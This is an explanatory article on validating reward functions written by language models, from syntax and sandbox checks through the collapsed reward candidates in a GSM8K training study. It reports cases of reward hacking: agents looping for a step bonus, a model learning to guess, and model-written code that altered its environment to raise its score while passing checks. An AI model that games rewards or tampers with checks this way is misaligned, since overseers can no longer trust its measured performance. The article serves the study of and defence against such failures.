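# Validating machine-generated reward functions: format, execution, semantic and behavioural checks, and what each can establish

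## What a machine-generated reward function is and what there is to check

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The reward function is the rule that computes this score. For most of the field's history, people wrote reward functions by hand and found it difficult. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% rated the results as sub-optimal. Language models now do part of this work by turning a task description into reward function code, which developers then use to train a robot controller, a game-playing agent or another language model.

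The code can be wrong in many ways, from a missing bracket to a rule that rewards the wrong behaviour. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highly, whether or not users wanted it. Engineers therefore check a generated reward function before and during training, and afterwards they examine what the trained system does.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

DoorKey-8x8 is a small task in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds that researchers use as test beds. The learner, called the agent, must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach a green goal square. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including the agent's position and direction, the key's location and whether the door is open. The agent observes only a 7×7 patch of cells. An *action* is one of seven numbered moves, such as turning left (0), moving forward (2) or picking something up (3). The *policy* is the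 learned rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*.

After each action the reward function gives a number, the *reward*. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the discounted sum of all the rewards along the trajectory:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

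Here $r_t$ is the reward after the $t$-th action, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps later keeps about 37% of its weight. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return over many episodes. Because the return is a sum, a small reward at every step can outweigh a large one that comes once. A constant reward $c$ that never stops adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $100c$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

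DoorKey's built-in reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it fails, according to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page. An agent that reaches the goal in half the maximum steps gets 0.55. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that nearly every step gives no reward, and an untrained agent may wander for thousands of episodes without once finding the key, the door and the goal in the right order. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the built-in reward alone for 3,000 episodes, and by the end the agents reached the goal in 2.3% of attempts.

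The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, extra reward for intermediate progress, such as 0.2 for picking up the key. With bonuses that people had tuned by hand, the success rate in the same experiment was 100%. A well-understood danger of shaping is that the agent may learn to collect the extra reward instead of reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this. If the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, the best policy stays the same. The terms cancel along a trajectory, so an agent cannot accumulate extra reward by walking in circles. Most shaping in practice, whether by people or by language models, uses plain bonuses that do not follow this formula and so lack this guarantee.

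### The task, the metric and the reward

The *intended task* is what a person wants the agent to do, and it may never have been written down in full. A *task metric* is a separate measure of success for judging policies. In DoorKey, it is the share of episodes that end on the green square. The reward function is the rule the agent learns from. It may contain terms that nobody cares about for their own sake, as long as training on them produces a policy that does well on the metric and also does what the person wanted.

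Ma and colleagues put the relation between reward and metric into a formula, adapting a definition from Singh and colleagues (2010). A reward design problem has a world $M$ with its states, actions and laws of motion; a set of possible reward functions; a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy; and a function $F$ that scores policies. The designer looks for the $R$ that makes

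$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

as large as possible, and can consult $F$ only by handing it a policy to score.

The intended task is not in this formula directly, but enters through $F$ and through the short English description given to the language model, and people can get either one wrong. For the task of opening a cabinet door with a robot arm, $F$ is 1 when the variable `cabinet_pos` exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise, so a pull that breaks the hinge scores the same as a gentle one. In some of the benchmark's other door tasks, the description and metric seem to conflict. The official description of DoorOpenInward specifies "a opened door to be closed", but its metric registers success when the door-handle distance is greater than 0.5. The description of DoorCloseInward specifies a closed door to be opened, but its metric requires a distance below 0.5. If that variable is the gap between two handles,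 as it seems to be, then each description specifies the opposite of what its metric rewards, and a generator that followed the English would do badly on the metric.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, notes that when a metric tests only the final state, a run can satisfy it exactly and still fail the task. A reward function can therefore agree perfectly with its metric and repeat the metric's mistake.

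### How a language model comes to write one

The language model that writes the reward function is the *generator*. Its prompt contains at least a description of the task and a list of the variables the function may use. In Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, the prompt opens "You are a reward engineer", includes the parts of the simulator's source code that define those variables, and forbids the generator from introducing others. The function it writes must return the total reward and its components.

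Minecraft has no similarly tidy source code to give the generator, so *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) supplies a written account of the game and a fixed set of inputs, including the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, and the agent's health. The generator decides only whether a situation is good, bad or neutral, and the system sets the size of the reward at ±1 for final outcomes and ±0.1 for intermediate signals. This prevents badly scaled rewards, but the generator can still assign a positive reward to the wrong event.

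Rewards of this kind belong to the first of two families, *reward code for control tasks*, which covers robots, games and grid worlds. The training program calls the reward function after every action and passes the result to the learning algorithm.

The second family consists of *graders* for language models. A grader accepts, rejects or scores an answer, or the outcome of a longer piece of work, often by running tests. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes a typical construction for training language models that operate software tools. A language model first breaks the task into a checklist of $K$ conditions. For each condition it then writes a function $f_k$ that reads the final state of the environment and returns True or False. The reward is the share of functions that return True:

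$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[f_k(S_{\text{final}}) = \text{True}\right]$$

Work that meets three of the four conditions scores 0.75. This partial credit rewards the learner for incremental progress, as shaping does in a grid world. But if the generator leaves a condition off the checklist, work that violates it can still receive full marks.

The two families tend to fail in different ways. Control rewards run at every step, so a small error adds up over an episode. A grader like EnvScaler's runs once, on finished work, and the main worry is that it will accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*).

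### Four claims about one function

"The reward function has been validated" can mean any of four things, depending on the check behind it.

| Check | What it examines | The claim at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The text of the function, without running it | The text is admissible: it parses, has the required inputs and uses only permitted variables |
| Execution check | The function as it runs | It runs safely and returns usable numbers |
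| Semantic check | The scores, without training a policy | The scores agree with the intended task |
| Behavioural check | A policy after training on the function | Training on the function yields the wanted behaviour |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. Admissible text may crash when run. Li and colleagues list errors such as an index beyond the end of a list or a dictionary key that no earlier line had set, some of which appeared only once the function was running in the game. A function that runs may still reward the wrong thing. MiniGrid's action 0 is a left turn, and code that treats it as a step in some compass direction will run without error and reward the agent for turning on the spot. Some published systems are checked only as far as the second claim. Wan and colleagues give the example of Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes code to monitor a robot at work.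 Each generated monitor is tested to confirm that it runs, but it is not compared with what the task requires.

The step from the third claim to the fourth fails for a different reason. The fourth claim depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, which is why $\mathcal{A}_M$ appears in the formula. For example, DoorKey's built-in reward function rewards only reaching the goal, with slightly more for reaching it quickly. It describes the task well, but agents trained on it succeeded 2.3% of the time. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may perform very differently when only the optimiser's settings change.

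Reward functions that pass format checks can still produce policies with very different success rates. When Wang and colleagues gave three language models a complete description of MiniGrid's interface, every function they evaluated passed the checks on syntax and permitted variables, but policies trained on the first-attempt functions averaged between 52% and 99.5% success, depending on the model and the task. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports a similar problem in web environments that language models write for training agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks in the raw environments could be completed. Rule-based checks removed simple structural errors but missed workflow defects that made tasks impossible.

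Every check can err in two ways. A *missed fault* is a faulty reward function that the check passes. At best it wastes a training run, and at worst it trains a policy to be good at the wrong task. A *false alarm* is a sound function that the check rejects. For example, a ban on all imports rejects a function that imports only a square root routine. Each false alarm does less harm than a missed fault, but in systems that send rejected code back to the generator for repair, it can turn a good function into a worse one.

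The chance that a function is faulty after passing a check depends on the generator as well as the check. Suppose a generator writes 100 functions, 40 of them faulty, and a check rejects three quarters of the faulty functions and a tenth of the sound ones. Then 64 functions pass, of which 10 (about 16%) are faulty. If the same check is applied to a weaker generator that writes 80 faulty functions in 100, 38 pass, of which 20 (about 53%) are faulty.

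### A function with a fault in it

The Python function below is an invented example for DoorKey-8x8, modelled on a failure that Wang and colleagues reported. It takes the inputs their system requires.

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    shaped = reward                      # the built-in reward

    if action == 2:                      # 2 = move forward
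        shaped += 0.02

    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and not state.get("key_taken"):
        shaped += 0.2                    # first time the agent holds the key
        state["key_taken"] = True

    if "opened door" in info["event_text"].lower() and not state.get("door_opened"):
        shaped += 0.2                    # first time the door opens
        state["door_opened"] = True

    return shaped, state
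```

The training program calls the function after every action. `obs` is what the agent sees, `reward` is the built-in reward for that step, and `terminated` and `truncated` record whether the episode has ended, by success or by timeout. `info` holds facts about the world in readable form, such as what the agent is carrying. Despite its name, `state` is a small memory that lasts for one episode, which the function uses to give the rewards for the key and the door only once each.

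The bonus for moving forward has no such limit. A generator might well include it, since an agent that never moves will never find the key. But the condition depends only on the action's number, not on whether the agent changes position, so an agent that pushes against a wall receives the same bonus as one that crosses the room. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from repeated forward actions approaches 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. The reward for reaching the goal is less than 1, however fast the agent gets there, and the key and the door together add at most 0.4. In the case Wang and colleagues observed, the agent learned to walk in circles collecting the forward bonus, and it reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

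## Checking the text: syntax, signature and permitted variables

Format checks need no simulator or training and take a fraction of a second, so a system can run them on every function the generator writes. They can detect only faults that are visible in the text of the generator's reply.

### From the reply to a syntax tree

A reply usually contains more than code, such as an explanation before the function, remarks after it, or a second version of it. The checking program must therefore extract the code, usually by looking for the markers that open and close a code block and then for a function with the expected name. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the validator rejected 29 of 109 replies from the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extraction failed for 14 of these, 11 contained forbidden imports, three returned the wrong kind of result, and one used `np`, the customary short name for the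 numerical library NumPy, without defining it. The same validator accepted all 156 replies from two Claude models. Most of these faults concern the packaging of the code, and the scoring rule in a rejected reply may have been good.

Next, a parser turns the code into an *abstract syntax tree*, a data structure that represents the grammar of the program. A missing bracket stops the parser. The two lines of the DoorKey function that reward moving forward become, slightly simplified:

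```
If(test = Compare(Name("action"), Eq, Constant(2)),
   body = [AugAssign(Name("shaped"), Add, Constant(0.02))])
```

If the text parses, it is grammatical Python. Parsing also produces the syntax tree that the remaining checks use, so it has to come first. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) applies Pylint, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, only to code that parses, because Pylint's findings on malformed code are unreliable.

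### Signature, imports and names

The *signature* is the function's name and its list of inputs. The checker tests whether it matches the required signature, which has seven inputs for DoorKey, and whether the function returns something. The checker can tell from the syntax tree that `return shaped, state` returns two items, but not whether the first will always be a finite number.

The import check compares each imported library with a list of permitted ones, mainly for safety, because code that can import anything can delete files or open network connections. Checkers often look for other dangerous constructions in the same pass. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), which deals with control rules rather than rewards, describes 29 checks on the syntax tree, including checks for forbidden modules, outputs outside their bounds and divisions with no guard against zero. One of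 its security checks raised false alarms because it did not recognise names defined in helper functions nested inside the main function.

To check variables, a program collects every name the code reads and removes the function's inputs, the names the code itself assigns, and the permitted built-in functions. Any name left over is undefined, and the generator has probably invented it. For a dictionary such as `info`, the program also compares each key with the documented fields. Wang and colleagues' interface guarantees nine of these. Checking keys catches some faults that running the function would miss. If the generator invents a field and writes `info.get("has_key")`, Python returns `None` without raising an error, and the bonus that depends on the field is never awarded. Keys that the code computes while running are harder to check. The program can either reject them all, including the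 harmless ones, or accept them all.

Variable names help only if the environment provides them. Many robot simulators supply the state as a plain list of numbers, in which `obs[7]` and `obs[8]` are equally permissible. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have a language model read a description of the system and match each position in the list to a name. The generator then works from that map. If an entry in the map were wrong, the resulting code would still be valid but would refer to the wrong joint.

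The DoorKey function passes all of these checks. It parses, takes the seven required inputs, returns two items and imports nothing. It reads only `carrying_type` and `event_text` from `info`, both of which are on the documented list, and its action number, 2, is within the permitted range of 0 to 6. The checks would reject a number outside that range, such as 7, but they would accept `action == 1`, which would reward the agent for turning right. Requiring named actions such as `Actions.forward` would catch invented names and make a wrong choice easier for a person to spot, but `Actions.right` would still be valid.

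When a check fails, many systems send the warning back to the generator for repair. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested this with three models on security faults. When the task required behaviour that a rule flagged, the models tended to remove it and break the program, even when the prompt told them to put the specification first. The analysers also flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark. Results may differ for reward code, but these broken repairs are a reason to keep the original function when a warning might be a false alarm.

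### L2HR: a filter in use

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, describe a system called L2HR (Language to Hierarchical Rewards) that relies on such a filter. It trains agents on long tasks that divide into subtasks, or *options*, such as fetching an object or delivering it. The task already has a reward of its own, and the generator writes additional rewards for *how* the user wants the task done. It writes one function for choosing the next option and another for the individual actions within an option:

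```python
def get_high_level_pref_gpt(state, prev_option, option): ...
def get_low_level_pref_gpt(state, option, action): ...
```

L2HR uses GPT-4o to generate eight candidates at a time and keeps those that compile and refer only to state, option and action variables in the prompt. Individual candidates often failed because of syntax errors or invalid variables, but at least one in each batch passed, so L2HR does not use a repair loop.

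For comparison, they also asked for *flat* rewards, which receive only the state and the current action. In one test environment, Rescue World, a robot delivers two kinds of supplies, and the user wants it to finish one kind before starting the other. A flat function has no access to what the robot delivered last, so the generator often invented a variable for it. The error rate for flat rewards was substantially higher in all three test environments.

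Here the generator's errors point to a fault in the signature. Suppose the robot can arrive in the same state $s^*$ after either of two subtasks, and the user wants a different next step in each case. A flat reward $r(s^*, a)$ gives the same number both times, so no flat function can express the preference. Qian and colleagues confirmed this with flat rewards written by experts. No policy trained on these rewards achieved the best possible score for delivery order, whereas every policy trained on expert-written hierarchical rewards did.

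As a side effect, the filter removes functions that openly refer to the missing information and keeps those that hide its absence. Qian and colleagues print a flat function that contains the line `recently_delivered = -1`, with a comment that the value is "To be inferred from context". The function then gives a bonus when the robot picks up an object whose code equals that variable. The codes on the map run from 0 to 10, so the robot can never earn the bonus, but the function passes because its text is valid and every name in it is defined.

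A published flat reward function for a cooking task has a subtler fault. The environment lists each movement as a horizontal step followed by a vertical one, but the function unpacks the pair as `dy, dx`. When the agent moves up, the function checks for the chopping board on the agent's left. Both variables exist, so a check on names cannot detect that they are swapped.

### Why a batch usually contains a pass

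If each candidate passes with probability $p$, and the candidates are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With eight candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 99.6% if the pass rate is 50%, 83% if it is 20%, and 34% if it is 5%. At a pass rate of 20%, reaching a 99% chance requires 21 candidates.

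In practice the formula overestimates the chance that a batch contains a pass, because candidates from one prompt share its omissions and the model's systematic errors. Suppose the pass rate is 90% for half of the prompts and 10% for the other half, for an average of 50%. A batch of eight almost always contains a pass for the easy prompts, but only 57% of the time for the hard ones. Overall, about 78% of batches contain a pass, compared with the 99.6% that the formula gives for a 50% pass rate. Drawing more candidates hardly helps if the prompt leaves out a variable that every sensible solution needs.

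Candidate reward functions may also differ less than they appear to. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examined a batch from Eureka for a task in which a four-legged robot runs forward. Two of the functions used different variable names, `forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`, for the same logic, so any error in that logic would affect both.

A larger batch makes it more likely that at least one reward function passes the format check, but a valid reward function is much easier to produce than a good one. Cardenoso and Caarls ran their system ten times on each of five robot tasks, with basic tests to ensure that the code was valid. The best of the ten final rewards beat the simulator's default reward on three tasks, but the average was worse than the default on all five.

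### Restricting what the generator can write

Another approach is to give the generator a smaller language in which some faults are impossible. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fix the form of the reward in advance:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is the gap between what the robot is doing and a target $\psi_i$, such as the difference between its actual and desired torso height. The function $n_i$ turns this gap into a nonnegative penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. People write the terms, and the generator sets targets and can switch terms off through calls such as `set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "apple")`. The prompt includes instructions not to invent functions or import any library except NumPy.

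If a checker enforces these rules, the generator cannot introduce a new variable or misread an action number. Since every term is a penalty, a robot cannot accumulate positive reward by repeating a useless movement. The rules would prevent the generator from writing the forward bonus in the DoorKey function.

The generator can still leave out a term or choose a bad target. Yu and colleagues normally have one model describe the motion in a template before a second model writes the calls. When they removed the first step, the second model's code for opening a drawer often rewarded the open drawer but omitted the term that brings the hand to the handle, even though every call was legal. The list of legal calls can itself be wrong. The published prompt for the four-legged robot names the hind feet `rear_left` and `rear_right` for one function, but its own example passes `back_left` to that function,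 so a checker built literally from the list would reject the example.

This restriction makes the system less flexible. It does not support rewards that change over time, and according to the paper, a request such as "walk gracefully" is hard to put into words. The system solved 90% of 17 tasks, against 50% for a baseline that combined ready-made movements. Neither baseline let the model write unrestricted reward code, so the experiment does not measure how the restriction affects performance.

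Another way to restrict the generator is to have it write a *reward machine*, a diagram of stages in which events move the agent from one stage to the next and each move carries a reward. *ARM-FM* (2025) has a model write these machines from task descriptions, including tasks with keys and doors. For DoorKey, the stages could be "no key", "has key", "door open" and "finished", with rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 for the moves between them. Walking forward does not change the stage, so it earns no reward. A program can search the whole diagram for loops that give reward repeatedly, and the search always ends because the diagram is finite. The search cannot establish whether the code that detects "door open" works, or whether the generator left out a stage. Because a reward machine has a finite number of stages, it cannot check that an agent returned exactly as many keys as it took if that number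 has no upper bound. In its simplest form, with a fixed reward for each move, it also cannot score how close a gripper is to a handle.

A *temporal-logic formula* states which sequences of events count as success. With F meaning "at some point from now on", the DoorKey task is

$$F(\text{key} \wedge F(\text{door open} \wedge F\,\text{goal})).$$

Software can check whether any sequence of events would satisfy a formula, and reject the formula if none would. A formula that wrongly puts the door before the key would still pass, because it is consistent. Standard formulas of this kind are either true or false for a given run, so they cannot express that one successful run was smoother than another. A reward based only on this true-or-false result is also as sparse as DoorKey's built-in reward.

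These restrictions suit a family of tasks that people understand well enough to choose the terms or events in advance. For an unfamiliar task, unrestricted code may be the only way to express what the user wants, and more of the validation then depends on the later checks.

### The limit in principle

Checking unrestricted code has a mathematical limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that if a property concerns what programs compute, and only some programs have it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

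No checker can correctly decide, for every reward function, whether it returns more than 1 for some input. For any program $P$, one can write a reward function that runs $P$ and then returns 2. This function returns more than 1 exactly when $P$ eventually stops. A perfect checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program. A checker can still prove properties of many programs and return "unknown" for the rest, and a sufficiently restricted language can avoid the problem altogether. The DoorKey function has no loops, and its three `if` statements allow at most eight paths. A checker could examine them all and prove that no single call adds more than 0.42 to the built-in reward. It could also prove that the function adds 0.02 for every forward action, including those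 against a wall. To classify that bonus as a fault, however, the checker would need a statement of the intended task, which the code does not contain.

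## Running the function in isolation

The DoorKey function has passed every check on its text but has not yet been run. An execution check loads the function into an isolated process, calls it on a few inputs and examines the results. This usually takes less than a second and needs no training.

### The sandbox

Generated code can do anything its environment allows, so the checking program first removes access to whatever a reward function does not need. Python keeps common functions such as `len` and `open` in a table of *built-ins*, which the sandbox replaces with a shorter one. Wang and colleagues leave little more than `math`, `abs`, `min`, `max` and `len`. *GRACE-DS* (2026), a training environment for agents that write data-science code, prevents code from accessing files or the network, launching other programs, or using built-ins such as `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code.

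Restricting the function to a short table of built-ins is weak protection by itself, because code can recover much of what was left out through references held by Python objects. It is safer to run the function in a separate process with no network connection, and to have the operating system limit its memory and running time. The time limit stops functions that would never finish and also catches slow ones, which matter because a reward function for a control task that takes 10 milliseconds per call adds almost three hours to a training run of a million steps.

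Strict limits cause false alarms. If the table omits `sorted`, a sound function that sorts distances will fail, and a busy machine can push a good function past its time limit. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a way to separate persistent faults from temporary ones. Before training a coding agent, its pipeline set up all 14,601 training environments in the sandbox that the agent would use. It marked environments that failed repeatably as invalid, and retried those that failed intermittently a limited number of times. If the broken environments had stayed in, they would have given the agent a score of zero however well it worked.

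### The trial call

The checking program then calls the function on *dummy inputs*, which are invented values of the right type and shape. For DoorKey these are a 7×7×3 array for what the agent sees, an action number, a built-in reward of 0, two flags set to False, an `info` dictionary and an empty memory. Different actions and `info` values give these results:

| Trial input | Reward returned |
|---|---|
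| Turn left, carrying nothing | 0 |
| Move forward, carrying nothing | 0.02 |
| Pick up, now carrying the key | 0.2 |
| The same call again, with the memory from the row above | 0 |
| Unlock the door, with the memory from the row above | 0.2 |

Each call returns a number and a dictionary, as the interface requires. A checker that accepts only floating-point numbers would wrongly reject the function when the built-in reward is the integer 0 and no bonus applies, because the function then returns an integer.

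When a grader scores a batch of answers, the checker also compares the number of scores with the number of answers. A grader that skips an unreadable answer might return seven scores for eight answers, and every score after the skipped one would then go to the wrong answer.

The checker also needs an explicit test that scores are finite. Python treats NaN ("not a number") as a floating-point number, so it passes a type check. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects scores above 10 also lets it through. One NaN turns the average of a batch into NaN, and a single training update can then spread it to every weight in the policy.

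To test repeatability, the checker calls the function twice on the same inputs. If the results differ, the function may depend on random numbers, the clock or a variable left over from an earlier call. The third and fourth rows of the table show how this test can raise a false alarm. The action and `info` are the same, but the reward drops from 0.2 to 0 because the function has recorded the key in the memory dictionary it receives. The checker therefore has to supply a fresh copy of that dictionary for each call.

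Comparing the inputs before and after the call reveals some side effects. The DoorKey function may change `state`, but it should leave `obs` and `info` alone, because other parts of the program read them. The risk of side effects is greater when generated code receives the live environment instead of a copy. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) applied a syntax check and a 50-step trial to policies written by language models. Code that altered the environment to raise its score passed both, partly because the syntax check could not distinguish reading a value from overwriting it.

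### Errors that appear only in training

A trial call tests only the inputs that someone thought to include. In DoorKey, `info["carrying_type"]` is `None` until the agent picks something up. If the generator had written `info["carrying_type"].lower() == "key"`, the function would pass a trial call with the value `"key"` but crash on the first step of real training.

Other errors take much longer to appear. A bonus of one divided by the distance to the goal fails only at the goal, where the distance is zero. Since an untrained agent rarely gets there, training could run for hours and then crash at the agent's first success. If the code uses NumPy, the division may instead produce an infinite reward and a warning that is easy to miss.

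The training setup can also cause errors. Robot simulators often run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. *RF-Agent* (2026) prompts the generator to write code compatible with TorchScript, a compiler for numerical programs, and to keep new arrays on the same device as the inputs. A function that breaks the device rule may pass a trial on an ordinary processor but fail on the graphics processor.

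The trial should therefore use the real compiler and hardware, and include inputs from actual episodes. Cardenoso and Caarls similarly use samples of recorded simulation data to test the generated functions that evaluate their trained policies. Recordings of an untrained agent will contain few successes, so an engineer should add successful episodes, from a scripted agent if necessary.

### Repair from the error trace

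When a function crashes, Python produces an *error trace* that gives the line and the kind of error. For the faulty key test above, it would end like this:

```
  File "reward.py", line 7, in reward_fn
    if info["carrying_type"].lower() == "key":
AttributeError: 'NoneType' object has no attribute 'lower'
```

As with warnings from format checks, many systems send the trace back to the generator for repair. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) repeated this until the code ran without errors, and the error rate fell from 10% to nearly zero. Limiting the generator to ready-made terms also helps. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) measured the fewest execution errors for a system limited in this way.

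Repair does not always succeed. Wang and colleagues allow up to three retries. In one of their experiments, so many functions for two simulated running robots still failed validation that only five of ten planned runs finished for one robot and four of ten for the other.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnosis from repair. If generated code crashes during training, the model receives the error trace, the environment's code and its own previous plan, and must explain the fault before a later step rewrites anything. The system builds rewards from reusable modules and returns to the previous set if no new version trains nearly as well as the best earlier one.

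The trace shows how the code failed, but not what the reward should have been. A generator could repair the faulty key test by wrapping the whole function in a `try` block that returns 0 after any error. The repaired function would pass the trial call that the original failed, but it would return 0 whenever the agent carries nothing. This would remove the bonus for opening the door if the agent has dropped the key, and even the built-in reward for reaching the goal empty-handed.

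### Fifty rewards for grade-school mathematics

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained a model with every reward function that passed an execution check, so *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* provides unusually direct evidence of what can pass such a check. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions. The model had to put its reasoning and final answer in separate tagged sections.

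Every run used three base rewards written in advance. Two of them gave a total of 5 points for correct formatting. The third gave 3 points for the right answer, 0.9 for an answer within 10% of it, 0.5 for one within 20%, and −1.5 for any other wrong answer. A missing answer scored −2.5. Each generated reward was added to these three.

The language model Kimi K2 wrote the candidates in five rounds of ten. Before each new round it received a ranking of the earlier ones. Every candidate had to pass four stages of validation:

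1. A check of the syntax tree rejected imports from outside a short list of standard libraries.
2. The validator executed the code with most built-ins removed.
3. It rebuilt the function with access only to `re` (Python's text-search library), `math` and the names of the tags, and applied resource limits.
4. It called the function on dummy inputs and confirmed that it returned a list of floating-point numbers of the right length.

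The survivors then went through 500 steps of training, at 40 to 50 minutes per candidate on one graphics card. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write four answers to a question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the total reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Only differences in reward within the group affect training, so a candidate function that scored every answer 0.0 would pass all four stages and teach the model nothing.

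Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They count a readable wrong answer as a false positive and an unreadable or missing one as a false negative. Every question is therefore right, wrong or missing, and F1 depends only on the accuracy $a$, the share of all questions answered correctly:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

Ranking by F1 thus gives the same order as ranking by accuracy, although the F1 values look higher.

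| Added to the three base rewards | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Best single candidate, `thinking_steps_count` | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| Best set of five, one from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% |
| `thinking_length_range` | 0.172 | 9.4% |
| `thinking_no_answer_leak` | 0.105 | 5.5% |
| `efficiency_vs_accuracy` | 0.059 | 3.0% |
| Five candidates drawn at random | 0.047 | 2.4% |

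The validator had accepted every candidate in this table. Most of the 50 scored between 0.55 and 0.65, close to the base rewards alone. The average rose from 0.596 in the first round, slightly worse than that baseline, to 0.632 in the fifth. That rise is hard to interpret because a single collapsed candidate can lower the average of a ten-candidate round by 0.055.

#### Why three candidates collapsed

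`thinking_length_range` gave 3 points if the reasoning was between 100 and 400 characters long and −1 otherwise. Harder problems need more than 400 characters of reasoning. With the base rewards included, a correct answer with 500 characters of reasoning earned 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 points. An answer that was 10% off, with 200 characters of reasoning, earned 0.9 + 5 + 3 = 8.9, so training favoured the short wrong answer.

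`thinking_no_answer_leak` subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and added one otherwise. It was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. But sound reasoning usually reaches the answer, so the model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guess.

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute all three failures to strong penalties with no correctness condition, which dominate training before the model has found good behaviour. This fits the two functions above but not `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, the worst of the three. That function gave 5 points for a *correct* answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and smaller bonuses for correct answers with longer reasoning. The trained model wrote almost no reasoning and got 1,270 of the 1,319 questions wrong. The paper explains in more detail that the brevity bonus dominated training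 before the model could solve problems. The model then almost never gave a correct answer, so the condition stopped mattering. If that is right, a correctness condition is not enough to make a reward safe. The three base rewards, which the paper recommends as a safeguard against such collapses, did not prevent any of them either.

The random set of five included `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, which the paper identifies as the main cause of that set's collapse. It also treats the result as evidence that ranked feedback, rather than just adding more rewards, produced the gains. One draw is weak support for this, because about 72% of random sets of five from this pool would contain none of the three collapsed candidates, and the experiment does not show how those sets would perform. It does show that one bad reward can ruin a combination, even when the other rewards include a direct check of the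 answer.

#### The audit and the ranking

The best candidate looks easy to exploit because `thinking_steps_count` gives 3 points for three or more lines of reasoning, whatever they contain. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore checked the trained model's answers for padding. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines of reasoning and incorrect ones 5.51, and the share of lines containing arithmetic was 63% for correct answers and 51% for incorrect ones. They concluded that the model was not simply padding its reasoning with empty lines.

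However, the function already ignores empty lines, so adding them would not have raised the reward. Padding lines would have to contain text, such as a restatement of the question. The arithmetic figures make large-scale padding of this kind unlikely, but a comparison with a model trained on the base rewards alone would have been a better test. The paper acknowledges that the audit does not rule out subtler forms of reward hacking.

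A more serious weakness is that the same 1,319 test questions were used to rank the candidates and to measure the final results. The highest of 50 noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck. If all the candidates were equally good, chance variation in the test questions could make the winner look up to about three percentage points better than it was. Training adds further variation, with three runs of the best set of five ranging from 62.7% to 66.0%. Variation of this size cannot explain a gain of 21 points over the base rewards, but it could easily change the order of the leading candidates. Ranking them on held-out training questions would have reserved the test set for the final results.

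### What a pass establishes

A pass shows that a program can safely call the function and get usable numbers back on the inputs tested. It gives almost no information about whether those numbers are right. A reward that raised accuracy by 21 points and one that lowered it by 41 both passed the same four stages.

Ordinary programming shows a similar pattern. In *DHRCL* (2026), about 14% of the programs that the trained model wrote for six coding benchmarks had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time. An execution check would catch these, but not the roughly 36% that ran normally and gave the wrong answer.

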